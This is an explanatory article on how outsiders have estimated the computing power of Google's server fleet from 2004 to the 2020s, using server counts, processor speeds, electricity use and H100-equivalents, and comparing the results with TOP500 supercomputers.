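# Estimating the computing power of a large technology company's server fleet, and comparing it with the largest supercomputers

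## What is being estimated, and the units it is measured in

A technology company's fleet is all the computers it owns, across all its data centres, whatever work they do. Google's includes the machines that run Search and YouTube, those it rents to cloud customers, and those it uses to train and run AI models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do not publish the total computing power of their fleets. Since 2004, outsiders have tried to estimate it from server counts, electricity use, suppliers' accounts, satellite images and occasional company remarks. Google's fleet has the longest record of such estimates.

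Some companies disclose more than others. In 2014 Vipul Naik compiled notes on the world's computing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He cited Google's and Facebook's own reports of their yearly electricity use, but found much less about Amazon's cloud business. Disclosure about AI hardware is similarly patchy a decade later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used...* (2026) that developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Companies seldom explain why, but the motive may be commercial. Disclosure would help a rival work out a company's costs and plans, and help a chip supplier judge how badly the company needs the next delivery.

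Forecasters want the figure because they need to know how much computing capacity exists and how fast it is growing to predict AI progress. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes this capacity as a critical input to the development, training and deployment of AI systems. Investors and journalists want to compare companies. Governments have an interest too, since the United States restricts exports of AI chips to China and can hardly judge the effect without some count of the chips on each side. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

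### The calculation behind every estimate

Almost all the estimates, old and new, rest on some part of the same multiplication:

*number of machines or chips × peak speed of each × share installed and working × share of peak reached*

The number of chips times their peak speed gives the fleet's speed on paper. Multiplying that by the share of chips installed and working, and by the share of peak speed that programs reach, gives the speed at which the fleet really computes. Suppose a company has bought a million chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations per second. The fleet's speed on paper is 2 × 10^21 operations per second. If 85% of the chips are installed and working, and the programs on them reach 40% of peak, the fleet performs 2 × 10^21 × 0.85 × 0.4, or 6.8 × 10^20 operations per second. (The shares are invented for the example.) Both figures are fair descriptions of the fleet, but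 the first is about three times the second. Many published estimates give only the first, so it matters which one an author means.

Each kind of evidence gives a different part of this calculation. A leaked or guessed server count gives the number of machines but not their speed. A chip supplier's revenue divided by a price per chip gives the number of chips sold, but not how many have been installed. Electricity use divided by the watts each machine draws gives the number of machines running, so the total number of machines and the share in use don't need separate estimates. Satellite images and building permits show how much equipment a site could hold and roughly when it could have started up. Once the chip model is known, its peak speed is easy to find on the manufacturer's specification sheet.

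The share of peak performance that a fleet reaches is the hardest part of the estimate to observe from outside. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) describes how Google measures it internally for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that it designs itself. The paper divides the fleet's efficiency into three parts, which an outsider's figure such as "40% of peak" combines into one guess. "Scheduling goodput" is the share of the fleet's total chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. "Runtime goodput" accounts for losses after a job has its chips, such as slow data loading or inefficient saving of progress. "Program goodput" compares a program's ideal running time, calculated from the AI model itself, with its actual running time.

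Errors in the links multiply because the links are multiplied together. If the chip count could be wrong by a factor of two and the speed per chip by another factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of four. Epoch AI handles this with Monte Carlo estimates, in which a program draws a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the ends of the interval around it. The quality of the interval depends on the input ranges, and Epoch AI acknowledges some guesswork in choosing them.

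### FLOP/s, peak speed and Linpack

The usual unit of computing speed is the floating-point operation per second, or FLOP/s. A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. Many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* counts that step as two operations, as chip makers do.

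Each prefix is a thousand times the one before: giga is 10^9, tera 10^12, peta 10^15, exa 10^18 and zetta 10^21. In 2014, Naik put a good home computer at 1 to 100 gigaFLOP/s and the leading supercomputers at 1 to 100 petaFLOP/s. A FLOP without the "per second" is an amount of work rather than a speed. A machine that sustains one exaFLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP. Writers on AI use FLOP for the total computation used to train a model and FLOP/s for the speed of the hardware, but the common spelling "FLOPS" can be read as either.

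Peak speed is calculated without running a program. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an Intel Itanium 2 processor, which completes 4 operations per clock tick at 1.5 billion ticks per second, for a peak of 6 gigaFLOP/s. The manufacturer in effect guarantees that no program will exceed this speed. Real programs run slower because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other machines. The rate a program reaches is its sustained speed.

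The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by sustained speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large, dense system of linear equations. The prescribed method takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations to solve *n* equations. A million equations take roughly 6.7 × 10^17 operations, so a machine that solved them in one second would score about 0.67 exaFLOP/s. Operators choose *n* to suit their machine and may tune the software. The list gives the best result, called Rmax, beside the theoretical peak, Rpeak.

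Linpack somewhat overstates a computer's performance. Its problem is very regular, as TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* points out, so scores come close to peak. The Chinese machine LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80% of its peak. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (蔺, 2026) reports that it was still first in November. TOP500 adds that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance, and two companion tests show this. HPCG imitates scientific programs that spend most of their time fetching data. HPL-MxP solves a Linpack-like problem but allows much of the arithmetic to use shorter, less precise numbers. In the June 2026 results from TOP500 (2026), the American machine El Capitan scored 1.809 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, 0.017 on HPCG and 16.7 on HPL-MxP, which is nearly a thousand times its HPCG score.

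Much of the gap between Linpack and HPL-MxP comes from the number format, which is how many bits each number takes up. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen decimal digits, which simulations of weather or nuclear explosions may need. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, but that is often enough for the arithmetic inside a neural network. A chip can also do far more 8-bit operations per second, because each one needs less circuitry and moves less data. Linpack scores must come from 64-bit arithmetic, and the rules exclude programs that find a rough answer in a shorter format and then refine it. AI chips are usually rated for 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. A speed in FLOP/s is therefore hard to interpret without the format, which people often leave out.

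### From servers to H100-equivalents

An ordinary server runs on a general-purpose processor, or CPU, which works quickly through a varied list of instructions. An accelerator is a chip that does the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs are another. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that 277 of the 500 supercomputers on the June list use accelerators or similar co-processors, though LineShine does not.

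A company may own a dozen models of accelerator with different speeds, so the number of chips is a poor measure of its computing power. Epoch AI converts them all to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia GPU that went on sale in 2022. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. For older chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses their 16-bit speed. In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 petaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, which gives the million TPUs a theoretical peak of about 4.6 zettaFLOP/s.

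H100e is an imperfect unit because two chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory, in how fast data moves in and out of it, and in how well their software works. Epoch AI calls the conversions approximate and considers them most accurate for training AI models, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. They are less accurate for inference, the running of a finished model for its users, because chips doing it often have to wait for data from memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with measured performance and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A count in H100e would have missed much of that growth.

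The method of estimating fleets also changed with the hardware. Until about 2014, estimators counted ordinary servers and multiplied by the speed of a typical CPU. Naik's own guess for Google, made at the end of that period, was about 100 petaFLOP/s, which he compared with the 34 petaFLOP/s of Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer. Estimates from the 2020s count only AI accelerators. Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not the millions of CPU servers that still handle email, storage and web pages.

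Treating both sets of numbers as one series would be badly misleading. At 2 petaFLOP/s each, fifty H100s match Naik's figure for the whole of Google. Some of this reflects real progress in chips, but Naik was comparing Google with machines ranked on 64-bit arithmetic, and the H100's 2 petaFLOP/s is an 8-bit speed. The two series also describe different equipment, so Google's total in H100e would not change if it scrapped every server Naik had in mind or bought twice as many.

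### Owned, switched on, or usable by one project

A figure for "Google's computing power" might mean what Google owns, what it has switched on, or what one project inside Google can use. Writers often fail to distinguish between these.

Most recent estimates are meant to cover the computing power a company owns, and deciding what it owns takes some judgement. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally rather than by strict legal criteria, because a data centre may belong partly to a developer or to outside investors. Chips that an AI company rents from a cloud provider count as the provider's.

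A company usually has less computing power running than it owns. Epoch AI's counts start mainly from the revenue of chip vendors, who book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers, and the finished servers can take weeks or months to get running after they arrive. If a fleet doubles every year and chips take three months to go from sale to operation, the working fleet is about 16% smaller than the purchased one. Purchase records also include chips that have since failed or been scrapped, unless the estimator subtracts them. Machines that are running may also use little of their capacity. Naik cites research by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that put the use of personal computers at only 6 to 9% of their installed capacity.

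The computing power available to one project may be more or less than its company owns. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it had the use of about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, narrowly the most of any AI developer. Google owns an enormous fleet but rents part of it to outside customers, including Anthropic, and uses another part for search, advertising and its other products. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its machines.

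Even a laboratory's share of computing power does not all go into one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. Its paper *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of the research and development spending goes on experiments and other preparatory work rather than on the run that produces the released model. If that held for OpenAI in 2025, its final training runs used less than a quarter of its computing power.

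## Multiplying a server count by a guessed processor speed

Outsiders first estimated the computing power of Google's fleet by multiplying a number of servers by a speed for each one, but they knew neither figure. They took the counts from a research paper, a stock-market filing and a newspaper's guess, and the speeds mostly from clock rates or Intel's claims. Bloggers did much of this work between 2004 and 2012, and they often passed figures along without their caveats.

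### Where the server counts came from

An early figure comes from Google's own paper *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003), which reported that the company's search engine ran on more than 15,000 ordinary PCs. The paper also compared the size of Google's infrastructure with that of the largest supercomputer installations. Several generations of machines were in service at once, from servers with a single 533 MHz Intel Celeron to servers with two 1.4 GHz Pentium IIIs. Google replaced them after two or three years. It bought whichever processors gave the most performance per dollar, which were not usually the fastest on sale.

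The three engineers illustrated the cost of such equipment with a retail price from late 2002, about $278,000 for a rack of 88 servers, each with two 2 GHz Xeon processors. Google built its own servers, so this was the price of comparable equipment, not what Google paid. The next count was nevertheless based on this quote.

Google filed to sell shares to the public in April 2004. The filing contained no server count, but Google's *Form S-1* (2004) did give the cost of its "information technology assets", which was $204.4 million at the end of 2003 and $258.8 million three months later. A blogger named Tristan Louis worked with $250 million. BoneThugND (2004), in *How Many Google Machines, Really?*, summarised his method for the readers of Slashdot, a technology news site:

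*$250 million ÷ $278,000 per rack ≈ 899 racks; 899 racks × 88 servers ≈ 79,000 servers*

This was the top of Louis's range, which *How many Google machines* (Batchelder, 2004) reported as 45,000 to 80,000 servers. The bottom may contain an error. A Slashdot commenter pointed out that $100 million would buy 359 racks, not the 539 in Louis's low case. Those 539 racks, or about 47,000 servers, would cost $150 million. With $100 million, the low case would have been fewer than 32,000 servers.

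The result also depends heavily on the date, because Google was buying servers quickly. The same division gives about 65,000 servers for December and 82,000 for March. The price per server is a bigger problem. Several Slashdot commenters objected that Google bought cheap parts in bulk and left out the cases. One priced a rack of 78 such servers at $139,600, including network switches, and arrived at about 135,000 machines. Others thought the count might be too high, since the $250 million could include cooling and other infrastructure. Louis told readers of a discussion thread, *The world's second biggest supercomputer?* (2004), that he had only wanted "a good ballpark".

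*Google IPO Filing Leaves Out a Lot*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that many analysts already believed Google had more than 100,000 servers, while the company would admit only to more than 10,000. The analysts' figure may partly reflect confusion between servers and processors. A participant in *The world's second biggest supercomputer?* recalled the New York Times reporting 100,000 computers, but the passage he quoted gave more than 54,000 servers containing about 100,000 processors. The New York Times attributed those figures to several people with knowledge of the system. They are probably the best check on Louis's method from that spring, and they fall within his range.

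In June 2006, the New York Times published the number that later estimators used most. *Hiding in Plain Sight, Google Seeks More Power* (2006) gave a "best guess" that Google had more than 450,000 servers in at least 25 locations, but did not say whose guess it was. The article also reported that Google had 8,000 computers in March 2001, a figure from a Microsoft researcher who had toured one of Google's computing centres and spoke anonymously. It put the number at 100,000 by 2003, which is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's own figure of 54,000 servers in 2004.

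Other writers then repeated it. eWeek's *How Google Works* cited "one estimate" of more than 450,000. In April 2008, Nielsen wrote in *How much power is used when you do a Google search?* that online estimates were typically about half a million machines, each comparable to a home computer. Neither offered new evidence for the count.

### From clock speed to FLOP/s

A server count has to be multiplied by a speed, and the easiest speed to find was the clock rate. Olandres, in *Just how big is the Google machine?*, listed Google's system as 63,272 machines with 126,544 processors and "253,088 GHz of processing power", which is the number of processors times 2 GHz. The figures match what $200 million would buy by Louis's method.

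A gigahertz is a billion clock ticks per second, and processors differ in how much arithmetic they do on each tick. Peak speed therefore needs a third factor:

*peak FLOP/s = number of cores × clock speed × floating-point operations per core per tick*

A core is a part of the chip that runs its own stream of instructions. A quad-core chip has four cores, and the processors Google used in 2003 had one. The number of operations per tick depends on the core's design and the number format. For example, a core with 128-bit registers can hold two 64-bit numbers or four 32-bit numbers in each register. If it can start one addition and one multiplication on whole registers at every tick, it performs four 64-bit operations or eight 32-bit operations per tick.

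Louis seems to have assumed one floating-point operation per clock tick, as a Slashdot commenter worked out from his totals, so 253,088 GHz becomes 253 teraFLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer when Louis wrote, Japan's Earth Simulator, had reached about 36 teraFLOP/s on Linpack, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab's new BlueGene/L re-establishes U.S. dominance in supercomputers*. Louis argued that Google's machines together were the most powerful computer in the world. *Tidbits from the S1, continued* (2004) repeated the claim and invited disagreement.

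The claim was plausible, but the sevenfold margin was very uncertain. The assumption of 2 GHz Xeons was based on the shop price, and the servers that Google's engineers had described were slower. At one operation per tick, a server with a 533 MHz Celeron performs about 0.5 gigaFLOP/s and one with two 1.4 GHz Pentium IIIs performs 2.8. The total for 63,272 servers is therefore between 34 and 177 teraFLOP/s, depending on the mix of the two types. Google would have retired many of the Celerons by 2004, so the upper part of the range is more likely, but at the low end the fleet would be no faster than a single supercomputer.

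Search also used very little of this floating-point capacity. Barroso and colleagues measured the program that looks up words in Google's index and found that it took 1.1 clock ticks per instruction. The program ran on a Pentium III that could issue three instructions per tick, so it reached about 30% of the chip's maximum instruction rate. Most of the work was decoding compressed lists and matching documents, which needs few floating-point operations. A FLOP/s figure for Google's fleet in these years therefore describes what the processors could have done on a different kind of program.

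### Turner's 50 petaFLOP/s

Brough Turner, a technology executive, set out his reasoning more fully than most. In May 2008 he read an article in EE Times about Roadrunner, IBM's new 1-petaFLOP/s supercomputer, and noticed that it left out Google. His reply, CircleID's *Google Surpasses Supercomputer Community, Unnoticed?*, rests on five assumptions:

- **Number of servers.** Turner started from the New York Times figure of 450,000 in mid-2006. Google had kept expanding, so he thought the number was well over 500,000, and he used 500,000 to be cautious.
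- **Age.** He assumed that no server was more than three years old and that the average was about 15 months. This came from the economics in Google's 2003 paper, although he misremembered the paper's server count as less than 15,000.
- **Hardware.** A new server in late 2007 or early 2008 had two quad-core Xeons running at 2.5 or 3 GHz.
- **Speed when new.** Intel claimed 77 to 81 gigaFLOP/s for the quad-core Xeon, so Turner gave a server with two of them 160.
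- **Discount.** He reduced 160 to 100, partly for "Intel hype" and partly because the average server would be a model from about January 2007.

Multiplying 500,000 servers by 100 gigaFLOP/s each gives 5 × 10^16 operations per second, or 50 petaFLOP/s. Turner gave a range of 20 to 100 petaFLOP/s but did not derive it. With 500,000 servers, that range would correspond to 40 to 200 gigaFLOP/s per server.

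Intel's figure is the weak point. Turner did not give its number format or say how many chips it covered, but we can check it with the formula. TOP500 lists an IBM cluster with 4,624 cores of the same kind of 2.5 GHz quad-core Xeon and a peak of 46,240 gigaFLOP/s, which is 10 gigaFLOP/s per core, or four 64-bit operations per tick. A quad-core chip therefore has a peak of 4 × 2.5 × 4 = 40 gigaFLOP/s, half the figure Turner took from Intel. At 3 GHz, its peak is 48 gigaFLOP/s.

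Intel was probably either using 32-bit numbers, on which the chip is twice as fast, or giving a figure for a server with two chips. With 32-bit numbers, a 2.5 GHz chip would have a peak of 80 gigaFLOP/s. The two-chip explanation seems more likely, because tests of such servers from the period came close to Intel's figure. De Gelas (2007), in *AMD's 3rd generation Opteron versus Intel's 45nm Xeon*, ran Linpack on servers with two 3 GHz quad-core Xeons and got 57 to 60.5 gigaFLOP/s, and reported 63 to 70 with a newer version of Intel's software. Such a server has a peak of 96, and Intel's engineers could plausibly have reached 77 to 81, or 80 to 84% of peak, with careful tuning. The range of 77 to 81 also looks more like a set of measurements than a theoretical peak, which would be one exact number for each clock speed.

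If so, Turner doubled a figure that already counted both chips. If Intel meant 32-bit numbers, 160 gigaFLOP/s was correct for a server's 32-bit peak but not comparable with Roadrunner, whose makers were preparing to run Linpack in 64-bit arithmetic. Either way, his discounted 100 gigaFLOP/s was above the 64-bit peak of the newest servers he described, and further above what an average server could do.

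In February 2007, Intel commissioned a test that included almost exactly the server Turner had in mind as average. According to Principled Technologies' *Linpack HPL performance on Intel- and AMD-processor-based servers* (2007), that server, with two 2.66 GHz quad-core Xeons, reached 63.5 gigaFLOP/s against a theoretical peak of 85. The other server, with two 2.8 GHz dual-core AMD Opterons, reached only 19.4 against a peak of 22. Its clock was slightly faster, but it had half as many cores, and each core could perform at most two 64-bit operations per tick instead of four.

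The AMD result matters because quad-core Xeons had been on sale only since late 2006. If the average server in May 2008 was 15 months old, a large part of the fleet must have been older than that, and few of those machines would have had quad-core chips. If half of Google's servers were like the Intel machine in the test and half were like the AMD one, the average peak would be about 54 gigaFLOP/s, and 500,000 servers would have a peak of 27 petaFLOP/s. This total is a little over half of Turner's figure and inside his range. Google's real mix is unknown, and its preference for cheap processors could have made the average even lower.

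Roadrunner's petaFLOP/s was measured on a real program, so the fairest comparison would also reduce Google's total from peak to sustained speed. Turner told a reader that Google connected its servers with Gigabit Ethernet, an ordinary office-network technology. The IBM cluster in the TOP500 list used the same kind of network and reached 21,272 gigaFLOP/s on Linpack, 46% of its peak. A Swedish cluster with the same 2.5 GHz Xeons but a much faster supercomputer network, InfiniBand, reached 86%, according to the rankings on Parallel.ru, a Russian site. At 46% of peak, Google's 27 petaFLOP/s becomes about 12, if each data centre ran the test separately and someone added up the scores. One of Turner's readers immediately questioned whether such a sum means anything.

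The server count could also have been too high. *Google spotlights data center inner workings*, a news article from the same month, multiplied 40 servers per rack by 150 racks per site and 36 sites to get more than 200,000 servers. If Google had only 216,000 servers, all as slow as the AMD machine and running at 46% of peak, the total would be 2.2 petaFLOP/s. Even this very pessimistic total is twice Roadrunner's speed. So Turner was right that Google's processors could together do more arithmetic than the largest supercomputer, but the factor might have been 10 or 20 instead of 50.

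### More servers, less computing power

An estimate from early 2012 used electricity consumption to put Google's fleet at about 1.8 million servers, and put its computing power at about 40 petaFLOP/s. That is 3.6 times as many servers as in Turner's estimate, but a fifth less computing power. Together, the two estimates would imply that Google had added more than a million servers and ended up with a slower fleet.

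The total fell because the assumed speed of a server dropped from 100 gigaFLOP/s to 22, although real servers had become faster. Twenty-two gigaFLOP/s is the peak speed of the dual-core AMD machine from the 2007 test. That is very low for 2012 as a peak speed, but more reasonable as a sustained speed for a fleet that included old and lightly equipped machines. Turner's 100 was too high for 2008 as either a peak or a sustained speed. A growth curve drawn through 50 and 40 petaFLOP/s would therefore reflect a change in the estimators' assumptions.

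Alertra's blog post *Google's World Dominating Supercomputer*, from later in 2012, reached a different total from almost the same server count. Google had just announced Compute Engine, a service for renting its machines, and demonstrated it by running a genome research problem on 600,000 cores. The post estimated that Google had 1.7 million servers with 13.6 million cores, or eight cores per server. It compared this with Sequoia, an IBM machine then first in the TOP500 list, which had 1,572,864 cores and a Linpack speed of 16.32 petaFLOP/s.

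Alertra wrote that Google had about 21 times as many cores as Sequoia. The correct ratio is 13.6 million ÷ 1.57 million, or 8.6. Alertra also forecast 19.2 million cores for the following year and called that 30 times Sequoia, when it is about 12 times. Both wrong ratios correspond to a supercomputer with roughly 640,000 cores, so Alertra may have divided by approximately the number of cores in Google's demonstration instead of the number in Sequoia.

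The post's conversion to FLOP/s contains another mistake. Alertra put the demonstration at about 4 petaFLOP/s and assumed that speed would rise in proportion to the number of cores. The whole fleet had 22.7 times as many cores as the demonstration, so the estimate should have been about 91 petaFLOP/s. The post instead gives "about 22 petaflops", apparently mistaking the multiplier for the result.

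Even the corrected core ratio overstates Google's lead. Sequoia averaged 10.4 gigaFLOP/s per core on Linpack, while the demonstration averaged 6.7 if the 4 petaFLOP/s figure is right. Sequoia's cores ran at 1.6 GHz, but each could perform eight operations per clock cycle. With 8.6 times as many cores, Google's fleet would therefore be only 5.6 times as fast. That still assumes that 13.6 million cores would work as efficiently as 600,000, which Alertra considered unrealistic.

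At 6.7 gigaFLOP/s per core, an eight-core server performs 53 gigaFLOP/s, well over twice the 22 in the other estimate from that year. Almost identical counts of Google's servers in 2012 could therefore give a total of 40 petaFLOP/s, about two and a half times Sequoia's speed, or 91 petaFLOP/s, more than five times its speed.

### How much each guess contributes to the error

The table multiplies the server counts from 2008 and 2012 by each of three possible speeds per server. The middle speed comes from the Compute Engine demonstration and is also close to the average for the half-Intel, half-AMD fleet of 2008.

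| Number of servers | At 22 gigaFLOP/s each | At 53 gigaFLOP/s each | At 100 gigaFLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (2008) | 11 petaFLOP/s | 27 petaFLOP/s | 50 petaFLOP/s |
| 1.8 million (2012) | 40 petaFLOP/s | 95 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s |

The choice of processor speed changes the total by a factor of 4.5 (across a row), which is more than the factor of 3.6 from nearly four years of fleet growth (down a column).

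The server counts were also uncertain, though apparently less so. If Google had 450,000 servers in mid-2006 and 1.8 million at the start of 2012, and the number grew at a steady rate, it would have had about 720,000 in May 2008. Turner's count of 500,000 would then have been about 30% too low, while his speed was nearly twice what the mixed fleet would suggest. These errors partly cancel, since 720,000 servers at 54 gigaFLOP/s make 39 petaFLOP/s, not far from his 50. This is fairly common in estimates with several factors, so a reasonable total doesn't show that the inputs were accurate.

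The agreement between published counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimators read one another and tended to accept numbers that sounded familiar. In 2014, for example, AIwire's *The Beginnings Of Hyperscale At Google* used a remark by Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's infrastructure, that three or four current servers could do the work of the 1,680 that the company ordered in 1999. The article divided 1,680 by four and by three to find that a new server was 420 to 560 times as fast as an old one. It then multiplied those ratios by 1,680 and got 705,600 to 940,800 machines, which "seems about right" for Google's search business.

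The calculation cannot give the size of the fleet. It multiplies a ratio of speeds by the size of an old order, which gives the number of old servers that would match the speed of 1,680 new ones. The result would have been the same if Google had owned ten thousand servers in 2014 or ten million. It was believable only because people already thought that Google had somewhat more than a million machines. Hölzle's remark was useful evidence about the other factor, the growth in speed per server, for which estimators had much less information.

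Multiplying a server count by a guessed processor speed can give an order of magnitude. For Google, the estimate is tens of petaFLOP/s at peak in 2008 and around 100 in 2012, with 40 at the cautious end. A list of the processors Google had bought would have narrowed these ranges more than a better server count. An outsider who knew in 2008 that Google owned exactly 500,000 servers could still have defended any total from 11 to about 40 petaFLOP/s.

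## Working back from electricity use

Electricity use is metered and billed, whereas server counts were usually guesses. Google kept its consumption secret until 2011, when it gave one researcher an upper limit and then published a total. Estimators could then work back from a measured quantity to the number of servers, although they still had to guess how much electricity each server used.

### From kilowatt-hours to servers

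Companies report the energy they use over a year, often in terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). Dividing it by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the average power. Cooling and power conversion take part of this, so the next step is to divide by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total power to the power that reaches its computers. Dividing the remainder by the average draw of one server gives the number of servers:

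*annual energy ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ PUE ÷ watts per server = number of servers*

Multiplying by a speed per server then gives FLOP/s, with all the difficulties of guessing that speed.

In *Fun with Energy Consumption Data*, the engineer James Hamilton used Facebook's electricity consumption to estimate its number of servers. Facebook's data centres drew about 58 MW at a PUE of 1.07, which left 54.27 MW for servers and storage. Hamilton thought Facebook's servers probably averaged 300 W or less. Facebook would have had 180,900 servers at 300 W each, 217,080 at 250 W, or 155,057 at 350 W. The power and PUE figures came from Facebook, so most of the uncertainty is in the watts per server.

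The figure for watts per server must be the average over a year, not the maximum that a server can draw. If servers that can draw 300 W average 200 W, an estimator who divides the fleet's average power by 300 W will miss a third of them.

### Koomey's 900,000 servers

The best-known estimate of this kind is by Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford University. The New York Times asked him to update his earlier work on the world's data centres, which he did in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey, 2011). His server counts came from the market research firm IDC, whose data left out Google because it assembled its own machines. He therefore estimated Google separately, in a table he labelled "educated guesswork".

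In May 2011 David Jacobowitz, who worked on energy at Google, told Koomey that the company's data centres used less than 1% of 198.8 TWh, the draft report's lower estimate of the electricity used by all the world's data centres in 2010. The limit was therefore 1.988 TWh a year, or an average of 227 MW. Koomey (2011) called this "an upper bound, not an exact number" in a blog post, *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*.

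The trade press reported a server count based on Google's electricity use. Miller (2011), in *Google Uses About 900,000 Servers*, wrote that the new energy data suggested a fleet of about 900,000, and asked whether guesses of more than a million had been too high. The Register (2011) stated the 900,000 figure as fact.

Koomey published the 900,000 figure, but his notes show that he started from a server count rather than from electricity use. He began with a million servers, a figure from the New York Times reporter Miguel Helft's sources, and reduced it by only a tenth to bring the electricity below Google's limit. Elektor's *Data Centers Use 1.3% of World's Total Electricity. A Decline in growth* is one of the few press accounts that describe this correctly. Koomey also based his 2005 count of 350,000 servers on the New York Times, scaling back the newspaper's "best guess" of 450,000 for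 2006.

His table gives enough detail to reconstruct the calculation:

1. An ordinary server drew about 243 W on average. Koomey assumed that Google's used 30% less, or 170 W, so 900,000 of them drew 153 MW.
2. He added about 12% for storage and another 12% for networking equipment, which brought the total to 190 MW.
3. Google had published a PUE of 1.16, and multiplying by it gives 220 MW, or 1.9 TWh a year.

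With a million servers, the same steps give 244 MW, which is over the limit.

One of the inputs seems inconsistent, however. Koomey's total for the world's ordinary servers was in effect based on 34.5 million machines, but he divided it by 31.6 million when he calculated Google's share, which raised the average draw from 222 W to 243 W. At 222 W, a million Google servers would have used 1.96 TWh, just inside the limit, and he would have had no reason to lower that number.

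Other assumptions matter about as much. The table shows the largest number of servers that fits under Google's limit when one assumption changes and Koomey's others stay the same.

| Assumption | Most servers under the limit |
|---|---|
| Koomey's own | 930,000 |
| Ordinary server draws 222 W | 1,010,000 |
| Google's servers save 20%, not 30% | 810,000 |
| Google's servers save 40%, not 30% | 1,080,000 |
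| Storage adds 24% and networking 15%, as in his world totals for 2010 | 830,000 |

So the maximum number of servers under this limit was between 0.8 and 1.1 million. This range is much narrower than earlier guesses had left, but still too wide to distinguish 900,000 servers from a million.

### The 260 megawatts

Five weeks after Koomey's report, Google published its electricity use for 2010. Associated Press' *Google reveals energy use to show search is green* (2011) put it at 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of about 260 MW.

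Accounts differ on what the total covered. Glanz (2011), in the New York Times article *Google Details Electricity Usage of Its Data Centers*, reported that the data centres drew almost 260 MW. Later in the article, Google's infrastructure chief, Urs Hölzle, explained that the figure covered all the company's operations, including its campuses and office parks. Associated Press also described it as the company's use.

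Hölzle's version fits better with what Jacobowitz had told Koomey. The exact total was 2.26 TWh, or 1.14% of 198.8 TWh. If the data centres had used all of it, they would have exceeded the 1% that Google had given as an upper limit four months earlier.

Koomey told MIT Technology Review's *What It Takes to Power Google* that data centres accounted for 80 to 90% of the 260 MW, or 208 to 234 MW. His August estimate of 220 MW is almost exactly in the middle of that range, but this is a weak test because he based the percentages on that estimate. The best independent check is Google's limit of 227 MW, which is 88% of the published total. It supports the upper part of Koomey's range, but the lower part depends on his model.

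Google's disclosure also did not confirm the watts per server. With Koomey's other assumptions unchanged, 208 to 234 MW would power 850,000 to 960,000 servers.

### Later counts, and a gigawatt that was 650 megawatts

The early-2012 estimate of 40 petaFLOP/s used a server count that James Pearn posted on the social network Google+. Google closed the network to the public in 2019, and the original post seems to be lost. A 2016 message on a German web forum, *Datencenter*, gives Pearn's figures of 1,791,040 servers in January 2012 and a projected 2,376,640 in early 2013, but omits his name and reasoning.

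Later electricity data suggest that Pearn's count was too high. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* gives an estimate of 4 TWh for the data centres' electricity use in 2014, an average of 457 MW. If their power grew at a steady rate from Koomey's 220 MW in 2010, it was about 290 MW in January 2012. Koomey's assumptions imply 244 W per server, including storage, networking and cooling, so 290 MW would run about 1.2 million servers. For Pearn to be right, the power per server would have had to fall to about 160 W in a year and a half. With 1.2 million servers at 53 gigaFLOP/s each, the middle of the three speeds tried earlier, Google's total for 2012 would be about 63 petaFLOP/s instead of 95.

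In 2013 the cartoonist Randall Munroe made a separate estimate in *Google's Datacenters on Punch Cards*, which answered a reader's question about data storage. He took the 258 MW that Google had reported for 2010, allowed 10 to 20% for cooling and other overhead, and divided by 215 W per server to get around a million servers. The 215 W came from a shipping-container data centre that Google had designed in 2005, though Munroe was unsure whether the company still used such containers. The 258 MW included electricity for offices, and without the offices the count would be nearer 900,000. Munroe's 215 W is close to Koomey's 211 W, which includes storage and networking but not cooling.

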